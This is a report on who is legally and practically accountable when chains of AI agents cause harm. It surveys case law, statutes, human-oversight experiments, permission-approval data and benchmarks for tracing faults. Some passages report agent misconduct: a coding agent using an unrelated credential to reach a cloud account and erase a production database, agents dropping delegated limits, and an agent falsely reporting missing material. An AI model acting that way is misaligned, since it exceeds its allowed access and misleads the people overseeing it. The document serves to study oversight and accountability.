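The reply is convincing against the worry that nobody fits the definition, provided it is enough to hold a firm accountable. The applicant in Cork can complain to the bank, whatever happened between the three agents. But Article 22 doesn't name an accountable human, and the reply doesn't identify one either.

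The reply is less useful when it fits several parties. The bank, the vendor and the broker all chose to deploy an agent, so the reply applies to all three and doesn't settle how they should divide the cost. A rule that placed the whole cost on the firm closest to the customer could also favour suppliers too much. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which can make it less effective when users have little practical control.

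Matthias's argument is mainly about someone who fits the definition but could not have affected the outcome. The traditional rules do identify a manufacturer or operator, but he thinks it would be unjust to hold that person responsible without control, so he concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible. The reply answers this objection for people like the head of lending, who decided how the bank would use its agent and could have set better rules. It does not answer it for the quality reviewer, because her employer's responsibility for the agents does not let her see that the record once showed 31 hours.

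## Court cases and general law when no statute names a person

Courts have begun to consider whether a firm is legally responsible for the software it deploys, but they have decided few such cases so far. Plaintiffs have relied on general rules about negligence, contract and discrimination, most of which lawmakers wrote without AI agents in mind.

### An airline and its chatbot

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

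In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

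Moffatt won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision doesn't make a company liable for every wrong answer. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on contract terms without supplying a copy and giving the tribunal no information about the chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

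The tribunal did not ask which employee had launched or checked the chatbot. It had no reason to, because Moffatt wanted a refund and the airline could pay it.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

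US discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an employer if employers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants, whether software or a person did the rejecting. She gave the example of a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor were liable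 as their agent. The CJEU closed a similar gap in *SCHUFA* by looking to the company that calculated the score.

The order also explains why an applicant can't sue the manager who switched the software on. In *Miller*, an earlier case, the appeals court held that individual supervisors are not liable as agents under two of the statutes. It reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers and so could hardly have meant to make individual employees liable, and that an employer that has to pay damages will correct its own staff. Judge Lin found that neither reason applied to a company like Workday. Under these statutes, a second firm can therefore be liable, but individual employees of either firm cannot.

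Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was an agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held Workday's liability under that law would be direct and would not depend on whether its customers were liable. On that reasoning, the supplier of a sub-agent could face a claim even if the firm that used it had done nothing wrong.

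Workday asked the court in November to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer configures the features and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the last point, many applicants could lose because they cannot show what happened to their applications, even though the law lets them sue the right company.

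Control is the weak point in the theory that a vendor is an agent. A legal agent must be subject to its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them in real time. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override individual rejections. This is a good argument about agency law, but it sets a low standard for control. An employer that has never audited anything would meet it, even if nobody there could have noticed a biased ranking.

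Chang would exempt a vendor that merely supplies a tool, such as a database with no scoring. In a delegation chain, that exemption would cover the vendor of a sub-agent that only retrieves applicants' CVs, but not the vendor of one that ranks the applicants.

### Contracts that software makes

The freight agents described at the beginning committed their firms to a booking that no human had read. US law has allowed for this since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or the terms they agreed to.

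UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and "person" includes a company. The drafters' comments treat a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters assumed programs would stay within their preset instructions. But they foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

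This works well when each side uses one agent. But in the freight chain, the carrier would argue that the manager's firm had used the orchestrator as its tool and must pay. The manager's firm would answer that the broker's agent had made the booking, so it was the broker's act. UETA does not settle whose tool a sub-agent is, so the outcome would depend on ordinary agency law and on what the carrier could reasonably believe about the broker's authority.

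Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that UETA could let a consumer reverse a purchase if her agent exceeded the agreed limit. UETA's text gives this only limited support. It lets an individual undo her own error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. If the agent that overspent counts as hers, the overspending was not her own error in dealing with someone else's agent. She would have a better argument if it counted as the agent of the company that runs it.

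The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A carrier that had seen the manager's fee ceiling might therefore be unable to enforce a higher fee, but it could enforce the fee if the ceiling was lost at an earlier handoff and the carrier never saw it.

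In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, judges did consider a human's state of mind when ruling on automated contracts. After a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price to customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. The contracts might have been void if B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about the price, but a program can't know anything. In 2020 the majority of the Court of Appeal therefore examined what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found for B2C2.

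The programmer's knowledge was informative because he had chosen the extreme price himself, as a fallback for when market data ran out. An AI agent may settle on a price that no programmer considered, and then a court would learn little from what the programmer knew. Even in this case, the programmer's knowledge was only evidence, and B2C2 was the party to the contracts.

### When the responsible person is the user

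General law sometimes identifies an accountable individual, but that person may be a customer rather than an executive. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that whoever directs an AI agent to access a password-protected website is responsible for that access, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). A customer who sends a shopping agent into her account with a retailer is therefore probably responsible for the agent's access.

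The user can decide whether to send the agent, but she may know very little about how it will behave. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions the user never sees. A ruling about access would be a weak basis for holding her responsible for that bias. The ruling is also harder to apply if her agent asks another company's agent to log in, because she and that company could each be said to have directed it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that important gaps in liability remain, especially for AI model developers.

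UK regulators have approached consumers' agents through the firms that sell them. On 30 October 2026 the four members of the DRCF published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as their use grows. In November the DRCF published a letter in which the same regulators told ministers what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

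Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority, one of the forum's four members, had already repeated its general position in June. She told a meeting in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026). That position is clear enough for a retailer's chatbot but harder to apply to a personal agent, because one company supplies it while it acts for somebody else. Statements like these show how regulators intend to use their powers, but they don't bind a court that has to decide who pays for a bad purchase.

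### Laws against blaming the machine

Under AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The freight broker could therefore blame the carrier for the excessive fee, but it could not claim that its own agent had acted autonomously.

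Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Jordan Mills, 2026). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

Even when the law removes an excuse, an injured person who sues for negligence must still prove that somebody was careless. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent will harm third parties. Under negligence law, a firm that took every sensible precaution could owe nothing to a stranger its agent had harmed. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on the AI company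 Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The case may show how far a developer's responsibility extends, but so far there are only allegations.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not require proof of carelessness. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including software that customers use over the internet. In a policy brief, the think tank interface expects EU product liability law to apply to AI agents but warns that their growing autonomy makes it harder to determine who should be liable.

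The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that her claim is likely to be right. That would help someone harmed by an agent whose workings she can't examine. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. That could include a sub-agent's supplier if the manufacturer built the sub-agent into its product.

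Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, certain property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally. The hospital patient who bled after two agents ordered a blood thinner might have a claim. The loan applicant in Cork would not, because a refused loan causes none of these kinds of damage. The freight manager's employer couldn't claim either. A manufacturer can be a human being, but the defendant will nearly always be a company.

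### Who pays when several firms are liable

Brinsa describes an accident that shows how several companies can contribute to a single loss. In April 2026 PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent that Cursor had built and that ran on a model from Anthropic. PocketOS had given the agent access to its files. When the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, it used a token from an unrelated file to get into PocketOS's account with a cloud provider. The provider accepted the token, and the agent erased the volume that held the production database.

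A court could divide the blame among such companies, but their contracts often largely determine how much each one pays. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at roughly a year's fees. A customer who paid $5,000 a year and lost $500,000 would recover one per cent of the loss from that supplier. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that *Mobley* will lead to disputes over indemnities, which are promises by one firm to cover another's losses, and to further claims against employers. An indemnity between Workday and an employer would decide which of them ultimately paid, but it wouldn't stop an applicant from suing either one. Under the Product Liability Directive, firms can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, and if several are liable for the same damage, each owes the full amount.

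Insolvency can break the chain of claims that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents. If the freight broker goes bankrupt before compensating the manager's firm for the overspend, the firm joins the broker's other creditors and may recover very little. Whatever the carrier owes the broker normally goes into the broker's estate for all its creditors, and the manager's firm may have no contract under which to sue the carrier directly. Where firms are jointly liable, the solvent ones bear this risk instead of the injured person, so a firm that did little wrong can end up owing most of the compensation. If none of them can pay, the directive allows but does not require EU countries to compensate the injured person through a special scheme.

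Lawmakers prefer to hold firms accountable partly because firms outlast their staff, but that reason fails when a firm goes bankrupt. The broker may no longer have anyone who can explain the booking, and its logs may have been lost with its servers. The engineer who ran its agent could still explain the booking, but finding her would require a record of her name.

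## Experiments on whether human reviewers can carry the responsibility

A court that found the engineer's name would know whom to question about the booking, but not whether she could have stopped it. Several of the laws compared here rely on a person who can stop or reverse a decision, such as the employee who reconsiders a loan refusal under the GDPR, the overseer under the AI Act and the quality reviewer in a drug factory. Researchers have tested people in similar positions, with mostly discouraging results.

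### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. Two of them, the power to change what happens and access to the relevant facts, are familiar from Jenkins and colleagues. The other two are enough self-control to direct her attention and act on her own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. A firm can grant authority in a job description, but it can't guarantee that a reviewer will still be concentrating at the end of a long shift, or that one whose bonus depends on speed will want to find mistakes.

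In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that agents make human oversight even harder. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves every message, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she only reads summaries, she may notice harm too late. For example, the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision. A reviewer who checked any one refusal would probably have approved it.

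Baum and colleagues also insist that institutions treat a reviewer's time and attention as a requirement. Suppose the bank that refused the applicant in Cork asks one overseer to check 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has 72 seconds per decision, or about 14 seconds per step if each decision took five steps and she checks them all. Many cases will be obvious and need less time, but in the Cork case she would have had about 14 seconds to open the wage lookup, see that it covered only one employer and wonder whether the applicant had a second job.

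### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can make a driver follow her satnav past a "road closed" sign, or a reviewer miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

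The European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked for both in an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. About a third worked without AI. The others saw grades from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

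Participants followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Those without AI tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women, even though they had received a warning and were free to ignore the grades.

Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades were two points apart, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Most of these professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, yet its advice still influenced them enough to change which sex was at a disadvantage. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers said that they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Better information would not solve this problem, because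 it lies in the reviewers' intentions.

The stakes were only a few euros, and participants chose between applicants instead of checking a finished decision. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

Gaudeul's participants could see all the information the AI had used about each applicant, but people who supervise agents often have to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a fault that the check missed. The researchers told participants that passing the check did not prove the code correct.

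Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a firm can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. At 10.8 minutes each, a reviewer could complete about 44 such tasks in an eight-hour day.

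Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The AI Act's requirement for competent overseers therefore seems sensible, provided that employers take it to mean competence in the work itself. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

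An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code had come in between.

Better displays have so far given reviewers limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. In one case the agent's log recorded three items in a takeaway order, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers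 often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, so a fluent explanation can mislead a reviewer.

Human involvement can still improve the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. In Magentic-UI, one of the systems studied, users can do much more than approve a finished answer: they can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any point. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

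### Approvals in everyday use

People may be more careful with their own projects than with a researcher's exercises. Anthropic can observe people working on their own projects in Claude Code, its coding agent, which until August 2026 asked by default for permission before it acted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

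Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data don't show how many mistakes these users missed.

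Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. A research vendor therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

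An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But the decline over a session fits the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

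Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. A plan gives people more to disagree with, which may explain part of the difference. The difference also suggests that people pay more attention to a single important proposal than to a small request that follows many others.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer has to stay good at work that she may no longer do herself. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for handling its failures. Colonoscopy is a useful test case because software can now point out possible growths to doctors during the examination.

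In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors but was not randomised. Seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could therefore explain the fall.

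Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software and did no worse than before once it was gone. The Norwegian study counted polyps instead of adenomas and followed few doctors, so it does not refute the Polish one, but it makes deskilling an open question. An employee who only reviews an agent's work may lose more practice than these doctors, who still performed every examination themselves.

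### Blame without control

Even an alert and skilled reviewer may have nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left them a choice of six, four, two or one action, though they could also reject everything on offer. People with one option made the best decisions, which is unsurprising because the software had removed the wrong ones. In the last emergency, where every action led to a crash, people with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

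The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, which are a poor guide to who deserves blame. These feelings still matter if lawmakers name an accountable person in the hope that she will take more care. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", which make an overseer feel responsible without letting her prevent the harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term "moral crumple zone", was more concerned with the blame that other people assign. A car's crumple zone protects the human inside, but in her metaphor the human takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, made fatal errors.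 Public discussion focused more on those errors than on the automation that had left the pilots so unprepared.

The quality reviewer who signed the altered batch record would be in a similar position. But Elish's argument doesn't excuse the testers who approved a clearly dangerous command, because they had it in front of them.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He concluded that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting an unreliable algorithm by saying that a human reviewer will catch its mistakes, and when the reviewer doesn't, attention shifts to her and away from the officials who bought it. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works,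 and submit both to public review.

The Joint Research Centre's results support him. A bank that used the generic system could truthfully say that a professional had made every choice, even though its customers still faced the discrimination. His criticism is weaker against a rule that makes firms check how well their reviewers perform, as the EU's draft Annex 22 would for some drug manufacturing, because those checks would produce something close to the evidence he asks for.

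### How to make review work better

Many of these reviewers worked under poor conditions that firms can change. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the underlying work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a more satisfying job could make people more willing to do it well.

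Software could also direct a reviewer to the choices that need checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that look for consequential choices an agent made without telling its user, and for the evidence behind those choices. In the Cork case, a good monitor would have flagged that the vendor's agent had treated wages from one employer as the applicant's whole income. Grunde-McLaughlin's display also listed assumptions but barely improved accuracy, so firms would need to test whether a monitor helps reviewers or only reassures them.

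The bank could also have its overseer check a random sample. If she reviews a tenth of the day's 400 decisions, she has 12 minutes for each. Suppose that 2 per cent of all decisions, or eight a day, are wrong, and that she recognises every wrong decision she reviews. Her sample would contain none of the eight on about 43 per cent of days, but a full five-day week would pass without her finding any only about once in 70 weeks. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the system has a fault, but it does little for most applicants, and the 360 decisions outside the sample would still be solely automated under Article 22.

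Baum and colleagues propose that humans do much of their work before the agent starts. The person in charge would specify the agent's purposes and limits, the considerations it must respect, and when it must stop and hand a case back. Afterwards she would look for patterns across many cases and revise her instructions. They admit that this could become "oversight theatre", with tidy documents and no real control. They think firms should postpone using any high-risk agent that can't meet their requirements for inspection and correction.

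This approach fits the experimental findings on attention. Dissanayake's participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, so a power to stop the agent is more useful when a clear signal prompts the overseer to use it. The approach also places more of the responsibility on someone like the head of lending, who has months to set good limits, than on an employee who has 72 seconds.

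### From single recommendations to chains

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Baum and colleagues' account does not cover systems of several interacting agents. None of the experiments described here measured how often a reviewer catches a mistake that one company's agent has passed to another company's agent.

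The broad findings probably carry over to chains of agents, because people will still tire and still trust plausible output, however many agents produced it. The percentages are less likely to carry over, and there are reasons to expect worse ones. Dissanayake's participants could read all the code, whereas a reviewer at the end of a chain may see only a summary. Mistakes also accumulate: if each of five steps is right 98 per cent of the time and errors occur independently, all five are right only about 90 per cent of the time. About 38 of the overseer's 400 decisions would then involve a mistake somewhere in the chain, compared with eight if there were only one step.

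A chain could make review easier in one respect, because agents can check the same fact in different ways. If the bank had asked a second agent to read the Cork applicant's bank statements, it would have found €2,300 a month where the data broker had reported €1,400. The bank could send the overseer only the cases where the agents disagree, which would give her fewer files and a reason to look closely at each one. This would fail if both agents relied on the same incomplete database, because they would agree on the wrong figure and she would never see the case.

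## Experiments and field data on tracing an act through several agents

If two agents share the same incomplete database, the applicant in Cork may have to find the mistake herself. She knows what she earns, so she can tell the bank that its income figure is wrong. Someone then has to trace the refusal back to the agent that made the mistake, and from that agent to a person. Since 2025 researchers have tested how well software can find the agent, but there is much less evidence about finding the person.

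### What each handoff has to record

To reconstruct a handoff, an investigator needs to know the instruction, the permission, the identity of whoever asked, the version of the software and the output. In the loan chain, the vendor's agent asked the data broker's agent for the applicant's wages:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The exact request, such as "total income" or "wages from this employer" | Whether the vendor's agent asked the wrong question |
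| Permission | The vendor's subscription and the loan application behind the request | Whether the vendor was entitled to look her up |
| Identity | The agent that asked, its company and the bank it was working for | Whom to question next |
| Version | The model, settings and standing instructions in use that day | Whether an update caused the error, and who approved it |
| Output | The figure of €1,400 and the employers it covered | Whether the broker or the vendor lost sight of the hotel job |

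Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded 220 failed runs of three agent systems. For each step they kept the agent's name, everything it had received before it acted, its answer and, where available, its raw exchanges with tools. They also kept each system's configuration and code. They listed no field for permission or for the person who wanted the task done. An outside investigator would need both, but they were helping developers debug their own systems.

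Information disappears when agents summarise. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) explain in *CoLFA* that agents repeat, paraphrase and modify the same content as they pass it along, so an investigator has to compare several versions of a fact to see where it changed. When agents work in parallel, a chronological log mixes their steps, and many unrelated entries may separate a request from its answer. In one collection of failed runs that Luo and colleagues used, the average run has 156 steps. Their software starts from the final result and follows the handoffs backwards. It was slightly more accurate than the best alternative in each of their four main tests, and processed 66 to 90 per cent less text.

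More is lost when a task passes from one company to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. When agents delegated, they sometimes dropped or changed a limit such as a price ceiling or a required approval, as happened to the freight manager's fee. Two parties' records of the same deal could disagree, and some final records had no link to the instruction that authorised the act.

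In one run, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but the report was with another agent it had never contacted. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't distinguish such a mistake from a lie without logs from the agent's own environment. They also found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs don't show how often these problems occur in business.

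Small gaps in logging add up along a chain. Suppose a chain has four handoffs, companies fully log each one 95 per cent of the time, and the lapses are independent. The share of chains with a complete record is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. With ten handoffs, it falls to about 60 per cent. For 95 per cent of four-handoff chains to have a complete record, companies would have to fully log each handoff about 98.7 per cent of the time.

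Lapses in real companies probably aren't independent, since one badly configured server can affect several handoffs. The share of complete chains would be 95 per cent if the four lapses always fell on the same chains and 80 per cent if they never coincided, so the estimate of 81 per cent is close to the worst case.

Better logging would also reduce the applicant's privacy, because three companies would hold details of her pay. Jenkins and colleagues call for records that let each party answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. They suggest layered audit trails, restricted access to incident records, and different retention periods for routine data and regulatory evidence.

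### Finding the fault in a log

Even when a log exists, someone has to read it to find which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this, Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. For each log, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log, and they were initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers.

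Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the mistake in each log. They gave it the whole log at once, had it go step by step until it flagged a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The first method was best at identifying the faulty agent, and the second was best at identifying the faulty step. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always missed the faulty step.

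Results in 2026 are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer models using only prompts in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Other researchers built software around the models. *DeFA* (2026), by Deng, Zheng and colleagues, describes a program that maps which earlier results each step used, looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and follows their effects to the final answer. In one log, an agent fetched a table of film rankings, another overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The program attributed the error to the agent that had overlooked the film, as the experts had.

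*BLADE* (2026), by Guo, Long and Zhang, adds a check on whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, to distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that only passed it on. In the Cork case, such a check might trace the error to the vendor's agent rather than the broker's.

| Test on Who&When | Logs | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each task | Short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
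| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Short | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Long | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Short and long | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The tests differ in their models and in whether the software was given the correct answer to the task, so small differences in results mean little. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be explained by these differences alone. Better models account for part of it, but method also matters. GLM-5.2, the model behind Deng and colleagues' best result, found the right step in only 17.9 per cent of logs when it read each log in one pass without their program.

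Even that result is wrong about the agent in more than a quarter of cases. If the agents belong to different companies, such an error could send the applicant or a regulator to the wrong company. Who&When doesn't test that situation. It also leaves out parallel work because it assumes that only one agent acts at a time.

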